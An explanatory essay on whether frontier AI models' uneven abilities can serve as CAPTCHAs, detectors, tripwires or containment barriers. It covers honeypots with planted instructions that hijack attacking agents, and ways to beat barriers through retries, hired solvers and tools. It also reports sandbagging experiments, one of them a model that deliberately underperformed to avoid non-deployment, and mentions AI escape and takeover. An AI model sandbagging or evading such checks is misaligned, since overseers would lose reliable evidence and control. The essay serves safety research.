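# Can the odd weaknesses of frontier AI models be relied on to contain or monitor them?

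## Uneven abilities and the proposals to use them as safeguards

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. Developers train it on very large amounts of text and images, then train it further by trial and feedback until it can answer questions, write programs and interpret pictures. Most current frontier models produce written reasoning, also called chain of thought, while working out an answer. An agent is a model that acts over many steps, for example by operating a browser or running code. Tool use is a model's use of code, search, specialised programs, other models or people to do part of a task.

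Frontier AI models do expert work in some fields but fail at some tasks that most people find easy. This unevenness relative to human abilities is usually called jaggedness. An odd weakness is a task that a frontier model fails even though most people find it easy or the model does seemingly harder tasks well. Security engineers have built safeguards on such weaknesses for over twenty years. The best known is the CAPTCHA, an automatic test that websites use to try to let people through and stop software. Now that the software may be a frontier model, it is an open question whether anyone should still depend on such safeguards, and whether they could also help detect or contain AI agents.

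### What the unevenness looks like

In *Phrase*, a note to a linguistics mailing list, O'Toole (2026) traced "jagged technological frontier" to a 2023 paper co-authored by Ethan Mollick, and "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in 2024. Karpathy's post, *Jagged Intelligence*, has the standard visual example. The best models of 2024 could identify thousands of species of dogs or flowers, yet could not tell whether two circles overlap. They also miscounted letters. GPT-4o, for example, found two r's in "barrier", which has three. Current models may not have these weaknesses.

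AI models also lose track of earlier information during long jobs. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists among the recurring problems of browser agents the loss of intermediate results from earlier steps, such as a partial count or an object's orientation, which the agent may be unable to look up again. A loss that would be minor in a five-step job can ruin one with five hundred steps. Similarly, general language models that could name a chess opening and explain its strategy have later in the same game tried to move pieces that were no longer on the board.

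*Jagged Intelligence* (Mitchell 2026), an essay with the same title as Karpathy's post, points out that a person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar tasks, whereas this is not true of AI. A very capable model may therefore still have a weakness to exploit, but finding it is little evidence that the model will fail at similar tasks.

### Why abilities are uneven

Most accounts begin with training data, which cover some tasks densely and others hardly at all. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, turned this into a small economic model. Tasks lie along a line. At scattered points on the line the AI has the right answer. Everywhere else it has to interpolate between the two nearest points, a and b, while the true answer wanders between them like a random walk. The expected squared error at a task x is then

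(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a).

This is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. Gaps vary in length, so reliability varies too, and the user cannot see where the long gaps are.

Gans illustrates the consequence with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the way on the long ones, so the average span they experience is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the way on the longer ones. On this model, scaling up an AI improves its general level of ability without making its abilities more even.

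A second cause is that developers can score only some tasks automatically. In the later stages of training, a model attempts a task many times, and the training process strengthens whatever led to a good score. This works best when a program can do the scoring and each new attempt takes few resources. Programs can check mathematical answers and run tests on code, which partly explains why models improved so quickly at both. In the Google DeepMind paper *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) suggest that such training may increase jaggedness by pushing models towards specific goals. But automatic scoring can't be the full explanation. Programs can score chess games perfectly, and general models still played chess badly, presumably because developers had spent little training on it.

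Other weaknesses come from the form in which information reaches the model. Text arrives as tokens, chunks that often hold several letters, so the model does not receive the r's in "barrier" as separate items. Images usually arrive as numerical summaries of small patches, which may be enough to identify a dog's breed but not to tell whether two outlines touch. Models have even more trouble with moving images. In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) found that many of the tasks on which agents fell short of people involved continuous motion. They think this is probably because the agents work from separate screenshots, and they expect the gap to shrink as models gain better support for video.

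All of this is plausible but hard to verify. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) explains that, in a large system, researchers rarely know which intermediate quantities a task requires, or whether the system computes and keeps them. The paper therefore studies an artificial task in which these quantities are known. A network receives a board of records and must predict the category of the next board, which depends on a sum over the current board and on a mode carried over from earlier ones. In learning to predict, the network acquired a patchy version of the sums, and this patchiness explained only part of its prediction failures, even in a toy problem designed for the purpose.

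People in the field also disagree about whether the unevenness will last. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that the problem is fundamental. Karpathy wrote in 2024 that the weaknesses were not fundamental. Morris and colleagues expect models' abilities to stay uneven but allow that the unevenness may be temporary.

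This dispute matters less for safeguards than it seems to, because a defender needs one particular gap in a model's abilities to persist, and permanent jaggedness would guarantee only that some gap exists. In Gans's bridge example, doubling the number of pylons leaves the bridge exactly as uneven as before but removes the 8-metre span.

### Measuring jaggedness

Morris and colleagues propose a way to put numbers on all this. They start from the fact that people are uneven too, so the yardstick for each task is how a human population performs on it. For task i, take the model's score xᵢ, subtract the human average μᵢ and divide by the human standard deviation σᵢ:

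zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ.

This z-score says how many standard deviations the model stands above or below the average person. Since models can be vastly superhuman at some tasks, Morris and colleagues clip the score at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result cannot swamp the rest. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the z-scores across all N tasks:

J = √[ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ],

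where z̄ is their mean. A model that beats people by the same margin at everything scores 0, and so does one that trails them by the same margin at everything.

Their worked example compares two Google models on two tests. AIME 2025 is a hard mathematics exam for school students, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
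|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (human mean 6.24, standard deviation 3.5) | 13.20, z = 1.99 | 14.25, z = 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (human mean 64.2%, standard deviation 22.8%) | 41%, z = −1.02 | 75%, z = 0.47 |
| Mean z-score | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | 1.50 | 0.91 |

If human scores follow a normal distribution, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at about the 16th percentile of people in visual reasoning and at about the 97th percentile of a much more select group in mathematics. Its successor improved a little in mathematics and a lot in visual reasoning, so the index fell.

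Morris and colleagues say that their two tasks only illustrate the method. With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores. The mathematics baseline consists of experts and the visual baseline does not, and a different choice of baseline would change the result. The index also does not show where the weaknesses lie, which requires the full profile of z-scores. Here, the profile shows a clear visual deficit in one model and an advantage over the average person in the next. The lifetime of a weakness is the time from the first clear report of it to the first released model that performs as well as ordinary people on the task.

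The method also simplifies by comparing a model without tools to people without tools. Morris and colleagues note that code, calculators and search could substantially change the performance of both, and they suggest measuring whole systems too. In practice, an agent that encounters a safeguard is usually a whole system.

### Barriers, detectors and tripwires

A barrier is a safeguard that works because the model lacks an ability needed to get past it. *CAPTCHA*, a 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, made the first rigorous case for one, using reasoning borrowed from cryptography. It ties the test to a problem that AI researchers agree is hard. By its definition, most people must pass the test, and any program that passes it too often must yield a solution to the hard problem. The paper relies on this link because nobody can prove that a program will never pass a test that people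 pass. The human brain is in effect a program that passes it. The test must work even if the attacker knows everything about it except its random choices.

Von Ahn and colleagues were candid that many AI researchers expected all such problems to fall eventually. They thought this tolerable. A CAPTCHA has to hold only for the moment in which someone answers it, and a website can switch to a new problem when the old one falls. They also called the arrangement a win-win, because a broken CAPTCHA means that somebody has solved a useful problem in AI. (The second win does not go to the website.)

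Liu and colleagues make the current version of the proposal. They argue that better models can now solve distorted text, image grids and logic puzzles, but that a "cognitive gap" persists in interactive tasks. They designed 27 families of puzzles around this gap. Some depend on shadows or reflections, others on evidence that appears only over time, on exact counts, on remembering earlier steps, or on dragging an object to the right place. On one jigsaw-like puzzle, an agent scrolled around and pressed Submit at the sixth step without ever dragging a piece. When the paper appeared, agents solved less than 10% of test items at the first attempt. A program can generate unlimited examples of most of these puzzles and check the answers by rule, which is convenient for a website, but a developer could just as easily use them to train a model.

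A detector is a safeguard that tells AI from people by how they do or fail a task, so a model may well succeed at the task and still be detected. Rmus and colleagues, from the company Proof of Human and Princeton University, propose a Process Turing Test, a set of 30 short tasks mostly taken from cognitive psychology. People and agents who do equally well on a CAPTCHA grid click through it in different orders, and similar traces appear in memory and decision tasks. On the 13 tasks where agents matched people's results, a classifier that looked at the process scored 0.88 at separating the two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A classifier that looked only at results scored 0.55. Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* argues that this kind of success against off-the-shelf agents establishes a gap only for current attackers, because any trait that gives an agent away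 can become a target for training.

A tripwire is a planted task, decoy or instruction that raises an alarm when an AI reacts to it in a telltale way. The idea comes from ordinary computer security, where, as *AgentShield* (2026) explains, defenders leave fake files, fake passwords or fake servers (honeypots) that only an intruder would touch. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) dates the version for language models to late 2024, when Reworr and Volkov built honeypots containing hidden instructions that led attacking agents to reveal themselves, and Pasquini and colleagues built ones that led the agents to sabotage their own attack. Heckel and Weller showed in the same month that planted instructions could disrupt such attacks. The odd weakness behind all three is that a model may obey instructions it merely comes across, which a human attacker would ignore.

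Developers now train models to resist planted instructions, and newer proposals rely less on such instructions. Pasquini and colleagues make the agent reveal something about itself to reach its goal. For instance, a fake deployment service demands a written change record before it releases credentials, and the record's wording helps identify the model. CHeaT places traps in a network to catch rogue agents, and the security company CyberArk suggested fake tools. *AgentShield* puts traps among an agent's own tools to show when an outsider has hijacked it. Some of these decoys hardly depend on an odd weakness, since a fake password works on anyone, including a person, who cannot tell it from a real one.

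### Few proposals concern containment

Nearly all of this work protects websites, servers or users against agents that somebody else controls or has hijacked. Very few authors propose that a developer use the odd weaknesses of its own AI systems to contain them. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) treats containment as the problem of safely testing a capable system that might tamper with its test environment, copy itself to the internet or persuade its operators to do something dangerous. More recent safety plans rely on training, monitoring and access control.

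Morris and colleagues come closest to the idea. They write that a highly jagged system may be a specialist that lacks the breadth to carry out complex plans alone. It would then depend on people to fill the gaps, and would arguably pose a lower risk of escaping control than one with more even abilities. But they also warn of a system with superhuman skill in a narrow domain and too little common sense to use it safely. They treat a rise in the minimum level of a system's general abilities as a warning sign too, since planning a biological attack or a cyberattack takes several skills together. These points support monitoring a system's profile of abilities, but Morris and colleagues do not suggest preserving a weakness as a safeguard. They say the link between jaggedness and real-world risk still needs empirical research.

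Other safety writing mostly treats weaknesses as a liability. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, starts from KataGo, a specialised program that plays Go at a superhuman level. An opponent trained with less than 14% of KataGo's computing budget beat it in 97% of games by exploiting its blind spots. The essay warns that many safety methods use one AI system to train or check another, and that the checker has blind spots too. An overseer who relies on a model's weaknesses therefore also has to account for the weaknesses of any model used to monitor it.

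Safety researchers have informally discussed using a model's weaknesses to monitor it. Trick prompts might, for example, get a model to disclose that it had broken into a server. The weakness would then be a monitoring handle, which is any property of a model that lets overseers see what it is doing. Another would be a need to write out long reasoning, which overseers could read. The standard reply is that a system able to improve itself would repair such flaws, so the period in which it was dangerous and still easy to trick might be short. A commenter on the forum post *the first agi may be a good engineer but bad strategist* imagined an early system whose blind spots spoil its takeover attempt and alert everyone in time, but considered this outcome lucky and moderately unlikely.

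## What a weakness must satisfy to be a dependable safeguard

Relying on a model's weakness means arguing that the model cannot do some harm because it lacks a skill the harm requires. Safety researchers call this an inability argument, and they have worked out in some detail what a good one needs. They usually make it as part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recounts that Britain introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. AI researchers have since borrowed the format.

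*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains the options with four reasons a diamond might be safe from a robber: the robber is an infant who cannot walk (inability), the robber is in jail (control), the robber would not steal (trustworthiness), or the head of a security firm vouches for the robber (deference). A barrier built on an odd weakness combines inability and control, because it confines the agent behind a puzzle the agent cannot solve.

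Clymer and colleagues ask for the same evidence for both kinds of argument. Testers must list the ways the system could cause harm and devise a safe stand-in, or proxy task, for each. They must show that the model fails the proxy tasks even after training on them, and that this training would have brought out the ability if the model had it. They must also argue that the model will stay incapable while it is in use, and that attackers are unlikely to find strategies the testers missed.

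Applied to odd weaknesses, and combined with what security engineers know about retries, this gives five conditions:

- The harmful act requires the weak skill.
- The whole system has the weakness, including its tools.
- The weakness remains when the model does its best.
- It holds up over repeated attempts.
- The next model has it too.

### The harm must require the weak skill

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an example in which a developer argues that its model cannot help an amateur attack critical infrastructure. The developer tests the model on proxy tasks, which are exercises in breaking into a practice system to find a hidden string. The model's failure on these tasks is reassuring if they resemble the steps of a real attack, or if scores on them strongly predict success at those steps. With a jagged model, such predictions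 are unreliable, because failure at one task is poor evidence of failure at similar ones. The defender therefore needs the harmful act to include the specific task the model fails.

Few harmful acts require a skill that models lack. Breaking into a server, for example, does not involve judging whether two circles overlap. A website can make that skill necessary by adding a puzzle, but only on the route the puzzle blocks. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, asks designers of nuclear site security to provide "balanced protection", so that an intruder meets comparably effective measures on every route. A website with a CAPTCHA on its sign-up page and nothing comparable on its programming interface does not provide balanced protection.

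*On Jaggedness* (2026) notes that an agent's chance of finishing a series of tasks is roughly the product of its chances at each one, so errors build up over long jobs and a single weak step can ruin a plan. But the essay also predicts that people will put together new series of tasks with no weak step, because doing so is profitable. An attacker can do the same, and needs only one plan that works.

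### The whole system must have the weakness

An agent that cannot do a step may be able to pass it to someone or something that can. In *On Jaggedness* this becomes a small formula. Let qᵢᴬᴵ be the model's chance of succeeding at step i, and qᵢᴴ a person's. If it is cheap to send each step to whichever is better, the chance of completing all n steps is

∏ max(qᵢᴴ, qᵢᴬᴵ).

Suppose a job has two steps, at each of which the model succeeds 95% of the time, and a CAPTCHA that it passes 5% of the time. Alone, the model finishes the job 4.5% of the time. With a hired person who passes the CAPTCHA 90% of the time, it finishes the job 81% of the time.

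Such people have long been for hire. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) found services selling answers for as little as $1 per thousand. New kinds of puzzle did not hold them up for long. In December 2009 Microsoft began using a CAPTCHA that asked visitors to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, and about five weeks later a service called DeCaptcher was selling answers to it at $4 per thousand. Its workers got 46.5% right, with a median response time of 39 seconds. A barrier therefore protects against a whole system only to the extent that the missing skill is expensive to buy.

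Goemans and colleagues want testers in the strictest tests to give the model a web browser, software for running it as an agent, and extra training on suitable examples. Testers should keep revising this setup until further work brings little improvement. Even then, an attacker may do better than the testers. A state, for example, may have a private collection of software flaws to train a model on.

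The usual remedy is a margin of safety. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing models on easier versions of the dangerous task, because a model that fails those too is presumably far from being able to do the task itself. This works less well for an odd weakness, since a model that fails even the easier versions may succeed at the dangerous task once it has a single extra tool.

### The model must be doing its best

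A model can fail a test it is able to pass, often because the testers used a poor prompt or too few examples. The more worrying possibility is sandbagging, in which the model deliberately underperforms.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a review that compares research on scheming AI with earlier attempts to find language in apes, describes two experiments. In one, researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might reveal dangerous information, and it did, which shows little more than obedience. In the other, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. It scored lower than it did without the warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. This is stronger evidence of scheming, although the researchers had supplied both the goal and the reason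 to underperform.

Clumsy sandbagging leaves traces. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), a small model told to do badly on multiple-choice questions picked option E or F more than half the time. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that better sandbagging is hard to spot. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which showed that they still had the ability. The other three were honest. The red team also gave some models distracting habits, such as using double negatives. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers from transcripts, prompts and readings of the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all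 three honest models.

The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. But it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove deceit. The blue team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with an artificial password lock may be easier to unlock than models that deliberately underperform without one. The study, with one blue team and five models, is also too small to estimate detection rates.

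A model could easily fake an odd weakness, because everybody expects AI models to have some, and this is a problem for anyone who wants to use such a weakness to contain it. The obvious check is to train a copy of the model on the puzzle and see whether it improves. If it does, the developer may not learn whether the original was sandbagging, but does learn that a single demonstration is enough to overcome the barrier.

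*Propensities Please* (2026) uses a test that avoids some of this. The model answers the same harmless questions twice, once without comment and once with a note saying that they test for dangerous abilities and that models with high scores will have those abilities removed. A lower score with the note suggests deliberate failure, whatever the model's true ability, though the comparison depends on the model believing the note.

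Deliberate failure matters most to a developer using a model's weaknesses to contain it. It matters much less to a website, because an outside agent trying to open an account needs to pass the CAPTCHA. Goemans and colleagues likewise consider sandbagging less relevant when the only concern is misuse by people.

### The weakness must survive repeated attempts

If a model passes a test with probability p, and attempts are independent, its chance of passing at least once in k attempts is

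1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A low pass rate offers little protection against software that can keep trying. Researchers have reported a pass rate of 31% against one CAPTCHA built on model weaknesses, which gives a 67% chance of getting through within three attempts. Even a pass rate of 5% gives a 92% chance within fifty.

The formula overstates the danger when puzzles vary widely in difficulty and the attacker can't switch to a different one. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a model up to 250 attempts at each of a set of real programming problems. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250, whereas the formula with p = 15.9% predicts practically all of them. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the gap. The chance of failing every attempt at a single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, as in the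 formula, but the average of that chance across a set of problems falls much more slowly when the model almost never solves some of them.

A website that issues a fresh puzzle after each failure gives up this advantage. Suppose a model passes half of a site's puzzles 62% of the time and never passes the other half, for an average of 31%. Its chance of getting through within three attempts is 67% if the puzzle changes each time but 47% if it stays the same, and more attempts can't raise the second figure above 50%. But repeating a puzzle gives the attacker time to work on it or send it to a person.

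The more common fix is to limit attempts. According to Motoyama and colleagues, many forums blocked a network address after five to seven failures. At a 5% pass rate, an attacker succeeds 23% of the time with five attempts, compared with 92% with fifty. The limit rarely affects honest users, since someone who passes three times in four would fail five times in a row only about once in a thousand. An attacker with ten addresses, however, has fifty attempts again, so the limit works only if it applies to something the attacker cannot easily get more of, such as a verified identity. A developer running an agent in a closed environment can enforce a limit better than a website can, because it can send every attempt through one checkpoint and stop the agent at the first failure. Even so, if the developer allows five attempts and will accept at most a 1% chance of a breach, the pass rate has to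 be about 0.2% or lower.

Defenders can also use repetition, by requiring several passes in a row. Von Ahn and colleagues point out that a program with a 10% pass rate passes twice in a row only 1% of the time. For a program with a 31% pass rate, requiring three passes in a row lowers the rate to 3%, but it also lowers a person's pass rate from 90% to 73%. An attacker who can run that program through the triple test fifty times still has a 78% chance of passing at least once.

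A more lenient version of the test sets a fixed number of rounds and admits anyone who passes enough of them. Von Ahn and colleagues estimate that the number of rounds needed grows with 1/(β − η)², where β is the human pass rate and η is the program's. If people pass 90% of the time and the best program improves from 10% to 80%, the test needs roughly 64 times as many rounds, which is more than most people will complete to open an email account.

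### The next model must have it too

The pass rate will change, and the theory behind CAPTCHAs allowed for this from the start. Von Ahn and colleagues call a problem hard if no current program solves more than a set share of cases in a set time and the AI community agrees that such a program would be difficult to write. For certain tests, they prove a link between passing the test and solving such a problem.

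In one of these tests the visitor sees two images and says whether the second is a distorted copy of the first. Anyone with a program that does this well can take a distorted image, compare it with every image in the collection, and choose among the apparent matches. If the program passes the test with probability η and the collection holds N images, this finds the original with probability at least

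η / (1 + 2N(1 − η)).

For a collection of 1,000 images, a program that passes the test 99.9% of the time can recover the original image at least a third of the time, which would be a real advance. For a program that passes 90% of the time, the guaranteed recovery rate is below 0.5%. The proof therefore links passing the test to progress in AI only for programs that pass almost every time, but a program with a much lower pass rate would already be a problem for a website.

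Cryptography also rests on problems that experts agree are hard but nobody has proved to be hard, such as factoring large numbers. But if attackers learn to factor 1024-bit numbers, users can move to 2048-bit keys. Von Ahn and colleagues concede that AI problems have nothing quite like this. Their substitute is to repeat the test, which becomes less effective as the gap between human and machine performance closes. A cryptographic problem can be as hard as the designer likes because the key holder has a secret that the attacker lacks. A CAPTCHA must stay easy enough for people with only ordinary human abilities, so once a model has those abilities too, the designer can't make the test hard enough to stop the model without also stopping people.

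Publishing the weakness speeds this up. Von Ahn and colleagues, who want the workings of every test to be public, observe that AI researchers have eventually solved most problems that were precisely stated and publicised. By 2003 a program could pass Yahoo's distorted-text test about 80% of the time. Today, developers can use the program that makes and marks a published CAPTCHA's puzzles to train a model to solve them.

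Keeping a weakness secret is not much of an alternative. Von Ahn and colleagues imagine a test based on paragraphs from a secret book. Anyone who obtained the book could pass the test without any advance in AI. Secrecy also prevents outside scrutiny, which might show that the weakness is less reliable than its owner believes, and each use of the weakness reveals something about it.

Paid solvers also undermine the idea that a CAPTCHA is useful even when broken, because breaking it advances AI. (One benefit von Ahn and colleagues had in mind was a better way to hide messages in pictures.) When a worker types the answer for a tenth of a cent, the website loses its protection without any progress in AI.

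A website can still rely on a weakness that lasts only a year or two, because it can replace the test. Containment is more demanding, since a safety case has to hold from the start of a system's development until its retirement. Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous abilities as practical and potentially strong evidence, but weak in scalability, meaning that the argument will not work for much more capable systems. They reason that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicts that inability arguments will work for early systems and then be replaced by other arguments.

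Waiting for the weakness to disappear is also a poor plan. *On Jaggedness* calls a model's worst-case performance a lagging indicator because by the time a very uneven model matches people at its worst tasks, it will be far ahead of them at most others. The model could still fail the puzzle when it has already become dangerous in every other way.

### Detectors must cope with rare targets

Detectors have the further problem that the thing they look for may be rare. Take a test that 90% of agents and 5% of people fail, on a site where 1 visitor in 100 is an agent. Of 10,000 visitors, 100 are agents, and 90 of them fail. The other 9,900 are people, and 495 of them fail. So 585 visitors fail altogether, and only about 15% of those are agents. In general, if agents are a share b of visitors and fail with probability d, while people fail with probability f, the share of agents among those who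 fail is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

In this example, half of the accusations would be right only if fewer than 1 person in 100 failed the test. But in Motoyama and colleagues' study of distorted words, people got 10% to 25% of them wrong.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied this reasoning to software that watches computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a small office with a million log entries a day, twenty of which come from two intrusions. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that catches all twenty must raise a false alarm on no more than about 1 in 100,000 innocent entries. If it produces a hundred false alarms a day, about 2% of its alarms are real, and Axelsson expected that by then nobody would care when the alarm went off. A developer watching its own agents for rare misbehaviour is in much the same position.

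A pass on the same test is far more reliable than a fail. In the first example, only 10 of the 9,415 visitors who pass are agents, about 1 in 1,000. It would therefore be reasonable to admit those who pass and give a second test to those who fail. If the two results are independent, about 77% of those who fail both are agents. The results may well not be independent, because some people fail for lasting reasons such as colour-blindness. A fail also becomes more reliable as agents become more common. If half of all visitors are agents, about 95% of those who fail the first test are agents. Tripwires avoid much of the problem of mistaking people for agents, provided that honest users have no reason to touch them.

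### A leaky barrier can still add cost and delay

The best reply to all this is that security rarely depends on perfect barriers. A lock that a burglar can pick in ten minutes is still worth having if the delay makes the burglary unprofitable or if somebody is likely to come by before he finishes.

Motoyama and colleagues found that CAPTCHAs reduced the profit from running automated software, though they did not keep it out. When CAPTCHA answers sell for $1 per thousand, opening an email account costs a spammer a tenth of a cent. On one estimate, each spam message brought in about a thousandth of a cent, so an account had to send about 100 messages before it paid for itself. If the provider closes the account sooner, the spammer loses money even though the CAPTCHA was solved. The provider can save more expensive checks, such as text messages to a phone, for accounts that approach the break-even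 point.

In 2010, cost also favoured websites over attackers who used software to solve CAPTCHAs. Motoyama and colleagues supposed that a program to solve one new kind of CAPTCHA would cost $10,000 to write and be right 30% of the time. It would need about 65 million attempts to become cheaper than hiring workers. Websites usually changed the test well before that, using a sudden change in the overall success rate to decide when. General AI models weaken this defence because the same model can attempt each new puzzle, so the attacker no longer has to write a new program every time.

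Cost deters people who rely on many small gains, such as spammers, but it does little to prevent a single act of great value. An agent trying to steal a company's model or its customers' data will not be put off by paying a tenth of a cent, or even a hundred dollars.

Delay can help there if it meets a condition used in protecting nuclear sites. After the first alarm, the guards must be able to respond in less time than the intruder still needs. Aragon (2013) calls this the principle of timely detection in *Physical Protection System Design*, a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. A fence that takes ten minutes to cut is useful if cutting it sets off an alarm and the guards are five minutes away. Without the alarm, it only delays the theft. Likewise, a CAPTCHA that occupies an agent for an hour protects nothing if nobody reads the logs until the next morning.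 In an incident involving PyPI, the public library of Python software, a CAPTCHA slowed a model but did not stop it.

The value of being noticed can be put in numbers. Suppose that the agent passes with probability p on each attempt, and that each failure has a probability q of alerting someone who stops it at once. The chance that it gets through before anyone stops it is

p / (p + (1 − p)q).

If an agent has a 5% chance of passing a barrier on each attempt and a 20% chance of being noticed after each failure, and it keeps trying until one or the other happens, it gets through 21% of the time. If the chance of being noticed is only 1%, it gets through 84% of the time. With a 31% pass rate and a 20% chance of being noticed, it gets through 69% of the time. A weak barrier with an attentive overseer can therefore stop a persistent agent more often than a stronger barrier that nobody is watching.

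Several imperfect barriers in a row may also be dependable when no single one is. If two barriers each let an agent through 5% of the time and their failures are independent, the agent gets through both 0.25% of the time. The IAEA advises that successive layers should ideally require different tactics to defeat. Two visual puzzles fall short of that standard, because one improvement in how models process images could let an agent solve both. A visual puzzle followed by a human's approval of the request is better, and most of the lasting protection comes from the human.

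## Experiments with CAPTCHAs built on model weaknesses

### How text, image and logic puzzles fell

The first CAPTCHAs relied on distorted text. Liu and colleagues cite a successful attack from 2003, the same year von Ahn and colleagues published the theory behind CAPTCHAs. Early attacks each worked on only one design, so a website could stay ahead by changing the distortion. That stopped working after researchers published general attacks on distorted text in 2014 and 2016.

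Websites had meanwhile turned to photo grids, in which visitors select every square that shows an object such as a traffic light. Liu and colleagues list attacks on these grids from 2016, 2020 and 2024, which used programs built for the task. By 2025, general models could also solve many of them. *Spatial CAPTCHA* (Kharlamova, He and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 150 puzzles from Google's reCAPTCHA service. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 55.3% of them, compared with 86.4% for people.

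The third generation required some reasoning too. The visitor might have to turn an object to face the right way, match icons, or swap two cells of a grid to complete a row ("Bingo"). *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, May 2025) tested agents on 225 puzzles of 20 types. People solved 93.3%, and the best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3, solved 40.0%. Nine months later, largely the same team (Liu and colleagues) reported that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved all the "Select Animal" puzzles and that models solved 80–90% of the "Bingo" puzzles.

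In one log, an agent solved a Bingo puzzle by taking a screenshot, writing the grid out as rows of text, going through possible swaps until it found one that completed a row, and making two clicks. Agents are now good at any puzzle that can be solved by a short search in which each step is easy to check.

Select Animal and Bingo were among the easier of the 20 types, however, and models still do worse than people on the full set. The closest thing to a retest is *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which used 4,000 new puzzles of the same 20 types. In results published in September 2026, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the older Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 49.4% and 69.2%, against 94.1% for people. A much smaller model that Zhang and colleagues trained on such puzzles did slightly better than all three. The puzzles and the software differ from those of 2025, so the rise from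 40% to 69% is only a rough measure of progress. The remaining gap gives a website little protection, because an agent that passes 69% of the time gets through nine times in ten if it has two attempts.

### Rotating, pointing and counting in still pictures

As the logic puzzles became less effective, designers looked for skills that general models still lacked. Kharlamova and colleagues chose spatial reasoning. They say that training data include little of it and that models' image-processing components handle it badly. Their puzzles, published in October 2025, test four abilities taken from cognitive psychology: judging positions within a frame of reference, seeing a scene from another viewpoint, mentally rotating objects, and following several transformations in a row. In some puzzles, objects hide part of the scene. A program builds each scene, computes the right answer from the geometry,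 adds wrong answers that differ only in the relevant spatial relation, and discards anything ambiguous.

Kharlamova and colleagues gave ten models 1,050 of these multiple-choice puzzles, of seven types. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with a pass rate of 31.0%.

| Ability | Random guessing | o4-mini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame of reference | 16.7% | 60.0% | 96.7% |
| Another viewpoint | 25.0% | 35.7% | 95.6% |
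| Mental rotation | 16.7% | 31.6% | 89.6% |
| Several transformations | 25.0% | 25.3% | 83.3% |
| All puzzles | 21.4% | 31.0% | 89.5% |

On the last ability, o4-mini did no better than chance, so the weakness was real. But the order of difficulty was the same for people as for the model. A website that used only the puzzles on which o4-mini did no better than chance would also turn away about one person in six.

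The human figures also need care. They come from 70 puzzles and 60 volunteers, with a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. A puzzle counted as solved if at least two volunteers got it right, a lenient standard that may overstate how often a single visitor would pass. Elsewhere in the paper, the human score is 99.8%.

The multiple-choice format would be a problem even if models had no spatial ability. A program that picks answers at random passes one puzzle in five, and it passes at least once in three attempts 51.1% of the time. On Google's image grids, random guessing succeeds 0.2% of the time. A website could fix this by asking for a position or a number instead of a choice from a short list.

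*COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, December 2025, since extended) tested which existing puzzles still worked. The researchers gave seven models 378 puzzles of 18 types from Luo and colleagues' collection, which mixes puzzles from live services with synthetic ones. Each model received the picture and the instruction and replied with an answer, such as a pair of coordinates, without operating a web page.

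The average pass rate was 42.3% with the website's own instructions and 43.4% with carefully rewritten ones. GPT-5, the best model, rose from 59.4% to 60.7%. Pass rates differed sharply between CAPTCHA types. Wang and colleagues classed eleven types as broken, including recognising animals, tracing coarse paths and Bingo, because the models together averaged more than 40% on them. A twelfth type was borderline, and the models averaged less than 20% on the remaining six.

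One of those six, which involves matching an object's rotation, soon looked shaky. GPT-5 solved none of these puzzles with instructions alone and half of them after seeing two worked examples. The five that Wang and colleagues still considered hard were:

- clicking icons in a given order;
- placing a dot at the end of a car's route;
- clicking the largest of several regions;
- adding up the numbers on a crowd of dice;
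- selecting every square of a picture that contains a given object.

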